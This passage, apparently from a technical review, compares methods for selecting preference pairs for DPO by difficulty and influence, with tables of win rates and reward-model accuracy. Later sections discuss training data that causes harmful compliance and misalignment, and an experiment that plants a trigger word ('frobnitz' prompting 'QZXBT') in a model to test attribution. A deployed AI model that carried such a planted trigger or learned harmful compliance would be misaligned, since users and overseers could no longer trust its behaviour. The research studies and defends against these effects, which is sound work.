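| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

The gain over a random subset is about 1 point each time. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 18% has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points, and none of these differences is convincing alone. But training on the hardest pairs also gave a higher raw win rate than training on random ones for all four datasets. Choosing the hardest pairs therefore probably helps a little, but much less than choosing easy pairs did for Deng and colleagues, who got a 7-point gain over random.

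The results for reward models are clearer. Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each subset and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs gave total accuracies 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than training on a random 10%. The full dataset still beat the hardest pairs in three of four comparisons. The gap was especially large for reasoning when the training data came from Skywork, where accuracy was 61% with the hardest pairs and 84% with the full dataset.

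Qi and colleagues also report that their method outperforms Selective DPO. However, they kept only 10% of the pairs for that comparison, rather than 50%, and the selection rule they describe combines large margins with low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Selective DPO in its original form.

### Keeping small gaps but training on them differently

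*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found moderate gaps between chosen and rejected responses beneficial, and two that favored larger gaps. Pang and colleagues keep every pair but change how the model learns from the ambiguous ones.

In a preliminary experiment for the MixDPO method, Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three UltraFeedback groups, divided by rating gap. Win rates fell as the gap shrank. MixDPO therefore applies DPO only to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs, without using the rejected ones. The results, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, depend heavily on the 0.5 threshold.

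| Pairs used for supervised fine-tuning | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Gap below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Gap below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Gap below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With the best threshold, MixDPO easily beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but it did worse on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, scoring 26.3% to ordinary DPO's 31.2%. Fine-tuning on the small-gap pairs instead of discarding them mainly improved the length-adjusted win rate. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to make responses too long. If so, a short round of fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs might help as much.

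One of their tests is evidence against that. They swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, using the hardest tenth for DPO and the other for fine-tuning, and the length-adjusted win rate fell to 8.7%. Either the hardest pairs do unusual damage under DPO or the result varies a lot between runs. Repeating the test with several seeds would show which.

### Why the results conflict

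The studies differ in so many ways that their conclusions aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Pairs kept | Share | Size of models | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest held-out loss | 50% | 3 to 14 billion | AlpacaEval 2, reward model |
| Lin and colleagues | Largest absolute reward gap | 40 to 60% | 3 to 7 billion | GPT-4 |
| Deng and colleagues | Largest combined margin | 2 to 10% | 3 to 14 billion | GPT-4, AlpacaEval 2 |
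| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed implicit margin | 10% | 2 and 8 billion | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Pang and colleagues | All, with fine-tuning on small rating gaps | 100% | 7 to 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 and others, GPT-4.1 |

Changing only **the scoring model** can reverse the conclusion about whether easy pairs are better than random ones. On TL;DR, Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 66% with the easiest pairs by external gap, 31% with the easiest by implicit margin, and 47% with random pairs. The disagreement between Gao's and Qi's groups could have a similar cause. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with models trained on the same dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model with a different training history, so their hardest tenth may include many pairs that were only moderately difficult for the model they trained. Scoring one dataset both ways would test this.

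**Wrong labels** account for part of the harm from hard pairs. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original labels less than 50% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Qi and colleagues' results on SHP also fit this explanation. Keeping the hardest 10% of pairs gave a RewardBench accuracy of 70.6%, but keeping the hardest 5% gave only 62.8%. Even 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop. The hardest pairs may contain so many wrong labels that they do harm unless they are mixed with better pairs.

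Errors can't be the whole explanation, because Wibisono and colleagues found an advantage for easy pairs even with an oracle. Lin and colleagues propose another reason, which is that a single label treats the chosen response as certain to win. Suppose a share $p$ of judges would prefer it and the reward model gives it a lead of $\Delta$. The loss averaged over many judges would exceed the loss from the single label by

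$$(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

They average the square of this quantity over the dataset and conclude that it is smallest when $p$ is high and consistent. This derivation treats $p$ and $\Delta$ as independent, although their method estimates $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$. With that substitution, the excess is zero for an exact tie, peaks at 0.28 for a gap of about 1.3 and shrinks again for larger gaps. The formula is therefore a reason to drop examples with medium gaps rather than ties, and the case for dropping ties depends on the experiments.

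Model size matters, but it can't explain the main disagreement, since both Gao's and Qi's groups trained models with 8 billion parameters. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the length-adjusted gain from pruning over the full dataset was 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. This agrees with the trend Gao and colleagues found.

A model's earlier training may also matter. Deng and colleagues tested pairs in which the prompt helps a model predict the two responses by similar amounts. On UltraFeedback, training on these pairs beat training on a random subset by 1.6 points for the base version of Llama-3-8B and by 5.5 points for the instruction-trained version. On a second dataset, it did 0.5 points worse than the random subset for the base version and 3.4 points better for the instruction-trained version. Perhaps a model that has already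 learned the obvious preferences benefits more from subtle ones.

The share of pairs kept affects how impressive a result looks, even without any ranking by difficulty. A random 2,000 pairs from TL;DR did better than the full 93,000 (46.5% compared with 36.8%), and a random tenth of Skywork did better than all of it. Outperforming the full dataset is therefore poor evidence that a difficulty score works. A better test is to compare the selected pairs with a random subset of the same size.

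Response length may explain much of Selective DPO's success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues had found a length-adjusted gain of 6.7 points with the same model and dataset, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on the judge or on training details.

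Length could account for about a quarter of the benefit from hard pairs. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs, its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the hardest pairs.

The evaluator's preferences sometimes match the selector's. Lin and colleagues pruned by gap, which left a dataset whose labels mostly matched GPT-4's judgments, and then used GPT-4 to judge the resulting models. A higher win rate with the same judge doesn't show that people would prefer the model trained on pruned data. The low scores for training on all of TL;DR may reflect the reverse problem, since people wrote those labels and may judge summaries differently from GPT-4.

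### Whether large gaps only mean better chosen responses

Pairs with large score gaps tend to have good chosen responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, a gap of 3 is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 4, while a gap of 0.5 can separate two poor responses. Pruning by gap therefore also selects for the quality of the chosen response, which might be the real source of the benefit.

Pan and colleagues argue that it mostly is. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

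$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and only $\pi_w$ remains, so the trained model writes responses exactly as good as the chosen ones. Changing the rejected responses often makes little difference. For example, replacing one kind of nonsense with another affects the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ only for text that the chosen responses never contain.

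The exponent lets DPO greatly magnify a small contrast. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 1.5 times as probable under $\pi_w$ as under $\pi_l$ has its reference probability multiplied by 58, before rescaling. Real training stops long before this point, and the formula doesn't account for responses sharing parameters. Even so, a modest contrast is enough to give DPO a strong direction, so widening the gap may add little.

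Pan and colleagues' experiments support this. Performance barely changed when they varied only the quality of the rejected responses, but rose consistently when they improved only the chosen ones. It also rose when they improved both and held the quality gap constant, which is the most direct evidence that quality matters separately from the gap.

A good chosen response isn't enough without a contrasting rejected one. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses and ignored the rejected ones. The model's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 1.7%. They also ran DPO separately on 2,000 pairs of equally good responses and 2,000 pairs of equally bad ones. The bad pairs gave slightly better results for Llama and the good ones for Mistral, but both sets left Llama below where it started. This fits the formula, because if $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the same, their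 ratio is 1 and the model learns nothing useful from DPO.

The most likely interpretation is that a pair needs some consistent difference between its responses, and that once it has one, the quality of the chosen response usually matters more than the size of the gap. But quality is hard to isolate from prompt difficulty. Djuhera and colleagues found that reward scores for both chosen and rejected responses tend to rise as prompts get harder, so selecting pairs with highly scored chosen responses could also shift a dataset toward harder prompts.

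### Which studies measured safety

Most of this evidence concerns general chat quality, which says little about a behavior such as complying with harmful requests.

| Study | Closest measure of a safety behavior | Result of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Harmlessness win rate for Llama-2-7B, with DPO | Rose from 58.8% to 68.2% |
| Qi and colleagues | Reward models' accuracy on safety comparisons | Rose by 1.4 to 4.3 points over all pairs |
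| Deng and colleagues | Win rate on Anthropic-HH for "helpful or harmless" | Fell from 92.0% to 90.3% with combined scores |
| Gao and colleagues | TruthfulQA, a test of repeating common falsehoods | Fell for three of four models |

Lin and colleagues also tested their reward models for sycophancy and for preferences associated with AI risk. Both varied considerably with the share of data used, but large-gap pruning didn't worsen either overall. Pang and colleagues measured win rates and performance on general benchmarks, and Wibisono and colleagues reported overall performance.

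Large-gap pruning improved harmlessness in Lin and colleagues' study, while keeping the hardest pairs improved safety in Qi and colleagues' study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a reward model can recognize the safer of two responses even if no language model has learned to write it. Neither study measured how often a language model complied with dangerous requests.

A pruning rule can protect a specific behavior without raising the win rate, so win rate alone is not enough to judge it. The similarity filter from *Unintentional Unalignment* kept refusal training from making a model less safe. But when Pang and colleagues applied it to UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.1% when the filter kept 90% of the pairs, and to 6.2% when it kept half.

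Difficulty pruning might also miss the data that caused a safety problem. If many other pairs reward compliance too, the poem pair probably has a low held-out loss, so Selective DPO would keep it.

### A procedure for pruning

A practitioner who wants to prune a dataset by difficulty can proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the measures.** Write down the behavior to change and the abilities to preserve, including mathematics or another skill that hard pairs may teach. Use one set of prompts to choose the share to keep and a separate set to report the result.
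2. **Score the pairs.** Use models that haven't trained on the pairs they score, and record the sign of each margin. If possible, compute a second score from an unrelated reward model and inspect the pairs on which the two disagree.
3. **Try several shares.** Keeping 20%, 50% and 80% will usually reveal whether performance rises or falls with more data. For a dataset with many kinds of prompts, prune within each kind so that mathematics or safety pairs don't disappear. Lin and colleagues did this with Anthropic-HH by preserving its ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs.
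4. **Train the controls.** For each share, train on the kept pairs and on the comparison sets below, from the same starting model and with the same number of steps.
5. **Repeat with several seeds.** If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five seeds per condition give a standard error of about 0.95 for the difference between two averages. That is enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, but not 1.

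| Comparison with the kept pairs | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random subset of equal size | Whether the difficulty ranking is useful at all |
| Random subset with similar lengths and chosen ratings | Whether difficulty matters apart from length and quality |
| Equal number of discarded pairs | Whether the discarded pairs are harmful or merely redundant |
| Full dataset | Whether pruning loses anything useful |

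Training for the same number of steps matters when comparing a pruned dataset with the full one, because a full pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128 takes about 478 steps and a pass over a tenth of it takes about 48. If the short run does better, the reason could be that the full run trained for too long. Saving a checkpoint of the full run at step 48 helps to check this, although the learning rate will usually be higher at that point than at the end of the short run.

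The learning rate and $\beta$ also matter, because training on easy pairs can change a model too much. When Deng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 easy pairs with $\beta = 0.01$, the models sometimes wrote repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected responses from −600 to −4,600, so the margin between them grew even as the model got worse. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented this.

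Training on the discarded pairs is the control researchers most often omit. If those pairs train a model about as well as a random subset does, they are redundant, and removing them saves computation but won't improve the model. If they leave the model worse than before training, as the tied pairs did for Llama-3-8B, they are probably mislabeled or show no consistent preference. It then helps to read a sample before deleting them, because mislabeled pairs may be worth correcting.

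Pruning by held-out loss rarely saves time in a single run. Pang and colleagues report that a full DPO run on UltraFeedback takes 40 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, so training the six half-sized scoring models takes about two hours, while keeping half the pairs saves 20 minutes. The extra time is easier to justify if developers expect to reuse the pruned dataset many times, or if it produces a clearly better model than a random subset does.

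## How well difficulty predicts influence

Pruning experiments measure how groups of easy or hard pairs affect a model, but they don't show whether a single pair's difficulty predicts its influence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on the training pairs for five passes of DPO. After each pass, they computed every training pair's difficulty, measured by its implicit reward margin, and its influence on the validation pairs. They computed influence without the Hessian, and a high score means that a pair should lower the validation loss.

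### Training on low, middle and high influence

At each checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues ranked the training pairs by influence and split them into thirds. They continued DPO on each third separately and tracked the loss and average margin on the 300 test pairs.

| Training pairs | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle third | Fell steadily | Rose |
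| Highest third | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

The lowest third did harm, as its scores predicted. The highest third should have helped the most, and at first it did lower the loss. Later, the average margin and the average loss both rose. This can happen even though a higher margin always means a lower loss for any one pair, as two invented outcomes for ten test pairs show.

| Margins of the ten pairs | Average margin | Average loss | Pairs ranked correctly |
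|---|---|---|---|
| Before: all at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 10 |
| After: three at 5, seven at −0.5 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 3 |
| After: nine at 2, one at −8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9 |

Raising a pair's margin from 2 to 5 lowers its loss by only 0.12, while dropping a pair's margin from 0.5 to −0.5 raises its loss by 0.50. A few large gains can therefore raise the average margin without offsetting the added loss from pairs whose margins fell.

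Zhang and colleagues believe the model overfitted as in the middle row, with big gains on a few pairs and declines on most. The pattern in the last row would produce the same curves but would be much less worrying for win rates. Measuring the share of test pairs ranked correctly would show which pattern occurred.

They also repeated the experiment with overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs, and saw the same patterns. The highest group differs from the middle one only in having the top fifth of pairs instead of those between the 20th and 40th percentiles, so the top fifth probably causes most of the overfitting.

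The highest-scoring pairs are worse than average ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the validation set. Some of its labels are subjective or wrong, so measured influence is a noisy version of true influence. They show that random errors lower the correlation between the two, so some of the top pairs don't belong there. But under their assumptions, this shouldn't make the top pairs worse than the middle ones. If the correlation is 0.8, a pair two standard deviations above average in measured influence is still expected to be 1.6 standard deviations above average in true influence.

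Redundancy is another possible cause. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained on 500 to 5,000 examples selected by ordinary influence did worse than one trained on random examples. The smaller selections came mostly from a few classes. Adding a term that penalizes similar examples fixed both problems. The highest third of preference pairs may likewise train the model on the same few things repeatedly.

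Gradient length could also matter. The score is a dot product, so pairs with long gradients tend to rank near the top or bottom, and training on them moves the model further at each step. An influence score estimates the effect of a small step, which is consistent with the loss falling at first.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual rule of keeping the highest-scoring pairs with what they call the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper percentile.

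### How strong the correlation is

At an early checkpoint, the correlation between implicit reward margin and influence was 0.67 for the Llama model. Easy pairs, meaning those with large margins, therefore tended to lower the validation loss.

Squaring 0.67 gives 0.45, so the margin explains about 45% of the variation in influence. The typical error in predicting a pair's influence falls by only 26% when the margin is known. If both scores follow a bell curve, the consequences for choosing individual pairs are roughly these:

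- Of two random pairs, the one with the higher margin also has the higher influence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.
- Of the pairs in the top third by margin, 64% are in the top third by influence, compared with 33% by chance.
- Of the pairs in the middle third by margin, only 43% are in the middle third by influence.

The last figure matters most if the middle third is the best to train on. A correlation of 0.67 is useful for finding groups of pairs with unusually high or low influence, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a particular pair.

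Zhang and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.77, for a score called the loss difference. To compute it, they train a second model on the validation pairs and subtract a training pair's loss under that model from its loss under the current one. This works because a dot product is symmetric. If a small step on pair $k$ lowers the validation loss, then a small step on the validation pairs lowers the loss on pair $k$ by a proportional amount.

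The loss difference estimates influence with little compute, but it doesn't measure difficulty. A pair whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 gets the same score as one whose loss falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The 0.77 also comes from the Qwen model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.67.

Both correlations weakened as training continued, but the correlation for the margin weakened faster. By the fifth pass, the margin's correlation with influence on Llama was 0.06, so the margin explained less than half a percent of the variation in influence.

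Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs by each score and compared each set with the one selected by truncated influence. The table gives the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller set.

| Selection | Model | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Margin | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Loss difference | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
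| Loss difference | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Both | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Both | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These overlaps are less impressive than they look. The overlap expected by chance equals the larger set's share of all pairs, so two random sets that each contain 60% of the data would score about 0.60. On Llama, the margin's overlap was still 0.55 in the fifth pass, when the margin was almost uncorrelated with influence. That suggests the chance level wasn't far below 0.55.

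### Where the correlation comes from

The influence formula doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. Influence is weight times agreement, and the weight falls as the margin rises, so if all pairs had the same positive agreement, the easiest would have the least influence. For the invented pair A (margin 2) to have more influence than pair C (margin −2), A's agreement must be over seven times C's, or C's must be negative.

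So agreement has to rise with the margin, and a rough calculation shows why it would early in training. Write $h_k = g_w - g_l$ for the direction in which pair $k$ pushes the model. Suppose training has so far moved the parameters a short distance $\eta$ along $d_{\text{train}}$, the combined direction of all the training pairs. Then

$$m_k \approx \beta\eta\; h_k\cdot d_{\text{train}}, \qquad I_k = \beta\,\sigma(-m_k)\; h_k\cdot d_{\text{val}}.$$

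The training and validation pairs are random samples from the same dataset, so $d_{\text{train}}$ and $d_{\text{val}}$ should be similar. A pair's margin is large when other training pairs express the same preference, and its influence is large when validation pairs do, so at this stage the margin is close to an influence score.

Zhang and colleagues give a less precise explanation, which is that training on a pair widens its margin and wider margins also improve the validation objective. But this is true of every pair, so it can't explain why some pairs have more influence than others.

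The calculation also suggests why the correlation later disappears. Pair $k$ is itself one of the pairs in $d_{\text{train}}$, and it contributes to its own margin in proportion to $|h_k|^2$, which is always positive. With each pass, the model memorizes the label further and the margin grows, whether or not the label is right. A mislabeled pair can go from a negative margin to a positive one while its influence stays negative. Meanwhile, correctly labeled pairs with large margins have weights near zero, so their influence shrinks.

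All the correlations come from pairs the model had already trained on, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.67 reflects memorization. My guess is that memorization lowers the correlation, since it adds something to the margin that has little to do with the validation set.

Margins on held-out pairs might therefore predict influence better. One could test this by training on half the pairs and computing both scores for the other half. Memorization should affect the loss difference less because that score compares the same pair under two models, which may explain why its correlation fell more slowly.

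### A cheap selector

Zhang and colleagues combined the two scores into a selection rule called LossDiff-IRM, which works in four steps:

1. Train the model for one pass on the training pairs.
2. Train a second model on the validation pairs.
3. Compute each training pair's loss difference and margin, and discard the pairs in the highest or lowest tenth by either score.
4. Train for two passes on the remaining pairs.

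With Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 5,000 pairs this way took 5 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the gradient-based influence scores. The 5 minutes don't include training the two models.

The test of the rule used UltraFeedback, with 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval prompts against the same model before DPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Training pairs | Share kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
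|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random | 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Largest GPT-4 rating gap | 64% | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Largest external reward gap | 64% | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Middle by margin | 80% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Middle by loss difference | 80% | 84.4% | 68.1% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Discarded by LossDiff-IRM | 36% | 61.2% | 58.3% |

LossDiff-IRM did best for both Llama and Qwen. The paper's headline gain of 13.58% is a relative increase, averaged over many models and benchmarks. The average gain from DPO across three benchmarks was 9.4 percentage points for Llama and 6.2 for Qwen.

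Selecting by the margin alone didn't help either of these models, but it improved three smaller Pythia models by 5 to 9 points on the same prompts. For the larger models, most of the benefit came from the loss difference, which depends on the validation set. Adding the margin contributed about 3 more points.

The size of the gains is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues added the validation pairs to the full training set, Llama's win rate fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. Adding similar data shouldn't do that much harm, so results may vary by several points between runs. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the percentile cutoffs on the benchmarks. The paper gives a cutoff of 10% for every model, but two of the Pythia models kept only 52% and 56% of the pairs. Cutoffs of 10% would have kept at least 60%, because two sets that each contain 80% of the data must share at least that much.

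The test on discarded pairs is more convincing. Training on those pairs still improved both models, with win rates above 50% against the starting model, but by much less than training on other data. The size of the discarded set doesn't explain the gap, because the validation set, a representative sample with only about 70% as many pairs, gave win rates of 73.3% for Llama and 67.8% for Qwen. However, the discarded set combines both ends of each ranking, so the test doesn't show whether removing the highest-scoring pairs helps.

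LossDiff-IRM also held up well when Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the validation labels at random.

| Validation labels flipped | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| 30% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 68.4% |

Even with 40% of the validation labels flipped, both models did better than with all the training data. This makes sense because the rule treats both ends of the ranking alike. If someone flipped every validation label, the loss differences would roughly change sign and the ranking would reverse, but the rule would still discard nearly the same pairs. The validation set mainly serves to identify pairs that strongly affect validation loss, whether they raise or lower it. Discarding the pairs with the largest gradients might work about as well, and would make a good control.

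Pythia-410M was small enough for Zhang and colleagues to select pairs directly by truncated influence. Training on those pairs gave a win rate of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM and 73.5% for all the data. If the two selections overlap as little as they did for the other small models, quite different sets of pairs can produce similar win rates.

### Whether the middle or the easiest pairs are best

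The pruning studies mostly favored easy pairs, and Wibisono and colleagues describe the findings on difficulty as contradictory even without this one. But "middle is best" refers to influence rather than difficulty, so the easy pairs and the middle pairs can be the same pairs. A pair that the model has learned well has a weight near zero, and so an influence near zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that such pairs fall in the middle of the influence ranking, and count them as good training data. They fall in the middle only if roughly as many pairs have negative influence as positive influence.

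The two methods still conflict in part. LossDiff-IRM discards the tenth of pairs with the highest margins, which Selective DPO would presumably keep. This may be because they measure difficulty differently. Selective DPO uses held-out loss, while LossDiff-IRM uses margins from a model that has trained on the pairs, so its highest tenth could include memorized pairs. In the table above, keeping the pairs with the largest external reward gaps achieved more than 60% of LossDiff-IRM's gain over training on the full dataset for both models, which also supports choosing easy pairs.

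Huang and colleagues combine the scores differently. Their "alignment potential" measures how far the model's implicit margin falls short of the margin an external reward model assigns. It favors pairs that are easy for the reward model but that the model being trained hasn't learned yet. The score resembles the influence formula because a low implicit margin gives a pair a large weight, while a large external margin suggests that the label is right. Zhang and colleagues report that LossDiff-IRM outperformed their baselines, which included alignment potential.

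### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a preference pair can help one model and harm another. Their main evidence is that LossDiff-IRM selected more similar sets for two Pythia models than for models from different families. A pair's gradient and margin depend on the model, so some difference is inevitable, but its size is uncertain. They trained all the parameters of the Pythia models but used LoRA and a learning rate 400 times as high for Llama and Qwen, so some of the difference between families may come from the training method. Two runs of the same model would also select somewhat different pairs, so the overlap between those runs would be the right baseline for the overlap between models.

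The pruning studies give mixed evidence on whether a pair's value depends on the model being trained. Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models, while Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use harder pairs. A direct test would be to select one set of pairs for Llama and another for Qwen, then train each model on both sets. If each model did clearly better with its own set, the dependence would be large enough to matter in practice.

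### When the behavior is narrower than general preference

The 0.67 correlation is for influence on general preference, as measured by UltraFeedback's labels. Harmful compliance needs a different measure, with its own direction $d_B$. The margin still depends on $h_k\cdot d_{\text{train}}$, so it predicts influence on that measure only to the extent that $d_B$ and $d_{\text{train}}$ are related. In the simplest case, where the pairs' directions are spread evenly, the correlation between $h_k\cdot d_{\text{train}}$ and $h_k\cdot d_B$ equals the cosine of the angle between $d_{\text{train}}$ and $d_B$. In that case, if the cosine is 0.1, the margin explains about 1% of the variation in influence.

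An easy pair can have almost no effect on a model's alignment behavior. Djuhera and colleagues found that in one dataset of coding pairs, the two responses often differ only in whether the code has inline comments. A model could probably learn that preference quickly and reach large margins without becoming more or less willing to help with a dangerous request.

A general validation set can also give an influence score the wrong sign. Suppose an analyst scored the poem pair using validation pairs from the OLMo 2 preference data. The same judge labeled those pairs by the same standard, so many of them may also reward compliance. If they do, the poem pair would appear helpful, and the analyst would keep it.

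Adding a few safety pairs to the validation set may not be enough to make the rule select for safety. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset based on Anthropic-HH, and the trained Pythia models' AlpacaEval win rates changed by at most about 3 points. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the validation set has little effect on which pairs the rule selects, which would be a drawback for anyone targeting one behavior. Win rates alone can't show which interpretation is right, because the added pairs might have changed how often the models refused harmful requests without affecting general quality.

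*PRISM* (2026) describes a method that selects data for a target behavior. It uses pairs of responses, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and gives more weight to pairs where the model already prefers the response that shows it, while the DPO validation loss does the opposite. *PRISM* argues that weighting all the pairs equally represents the behavior less accurately, unless their gradients point the same way.

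Keeping the middle of the ranking is also a poor strategy for targeting a specific behavior. If the measure is the harmful response rate, the pairs at the top should be removed, but LossDiff-IRM would discard the pairs at the bottom too, which teach the model to refuse.

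## Checking whether the scores found real causes

An influence score or probe score predicts how a model would change if its training data changed. Retraining on the changed data tests the prediction. Goodfire's probe passed this test in OLMo 2, where removing 30,000 flagged pairs cut harmful responses by 63%. Later studies include one clear success, one in which a much cruder ranking did about as well, and one in which removing flagged pairs changed almost nothing.

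### Bad advice in supervised fine-tuning

Paulo and colleagues tested influence scores on single responses rather than preference pairs. In their experiment with bad career advice, removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered Olmo 3's misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each rate comes from 12 retrainings, which combined four random initializations with three orderings of the data. After each retraining, the model answered 44 questions ten times each, giving 5,280 responses per rate, so a gap of 5 points is unlikely to be noise.

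Removing the lowest-ranked examples of bad advice can make a model worse, because the more harmful examples then make up a larger share of the dataset. The lowest-ranked examples are still harmful, since a model trained only on them became misaligned. An influence score is always relative to the rest of the data, so a low score in one dataset doesn't make an example safe to use in another.

The highest-ranked advice tends to be absurd. In one example, a paralegal wants to move into tech, and the assistant says to learn COBOL or get a typewriting certificate. In an example near the bottom, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses, and the assistant recommends a beginner's course. An LLM judge's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by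 influence did.

Removing the two ends of a ranking doesn't test the order in the middle, so Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, the model trained on the lowest group had a misalignment rate about 20 points lower, and the one trained on the highest group had a rate about 20 points higher. Between those groups, the rate mostly rose with influence, though not at every step.

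They also ranked the examples by training loss, the closest thing to a difficulty score in this data. Both loss and length had little or no predictive value. Loss, like the margin in DPO, doesn't measure the direction in which an example moves the model.

WildGuard, an open classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, was a stronger baseline. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC influence scores. Yet removing the top 20% by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the top 20% by WildGuard, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. The gap was larger when all the advice was bad, where removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect. A high AUC for finding bad content therefore doesn't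 prove that a score finds causes, because how harmful an example looks is different from how much it changes the model.

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether an example's value depends on the model. They scored the data with models from the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families, then filtered one model's training data using another's scores. This usually still worked, but a model's own scores generally worked best. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. No such test exists for preference pairs, but these results suggest that scores from a different model are considerably less accurate.

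The researchers computed influence from the same 44 questions they used to evaluate the retrained models, which someone could object to. However, when they computed influence from only 22 of the questions, the results on all 44 were similar. Scores based on one category of question, such as the model's worldview, also predicted behavior on the others, such as safety emergencies.

### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

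In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training responses, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the rollouts that taught a behavior. Nautiyal planted a behavior so that the right answer would be known in advance. A short round of supervised training first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model was then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. In the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus by including QZXBT, and a good method should be able to find the rollouts that earned it.

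Those rollouts probably did strengthen the behavior. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the boosted rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing.

Nautiyal then compared gradient methods with a ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behavior. In the table, precision is the share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus. The AUC comes from a finer test that compared new responses to the same prompt, with and without QZXBT, and adjusted for each response's probability under the model.

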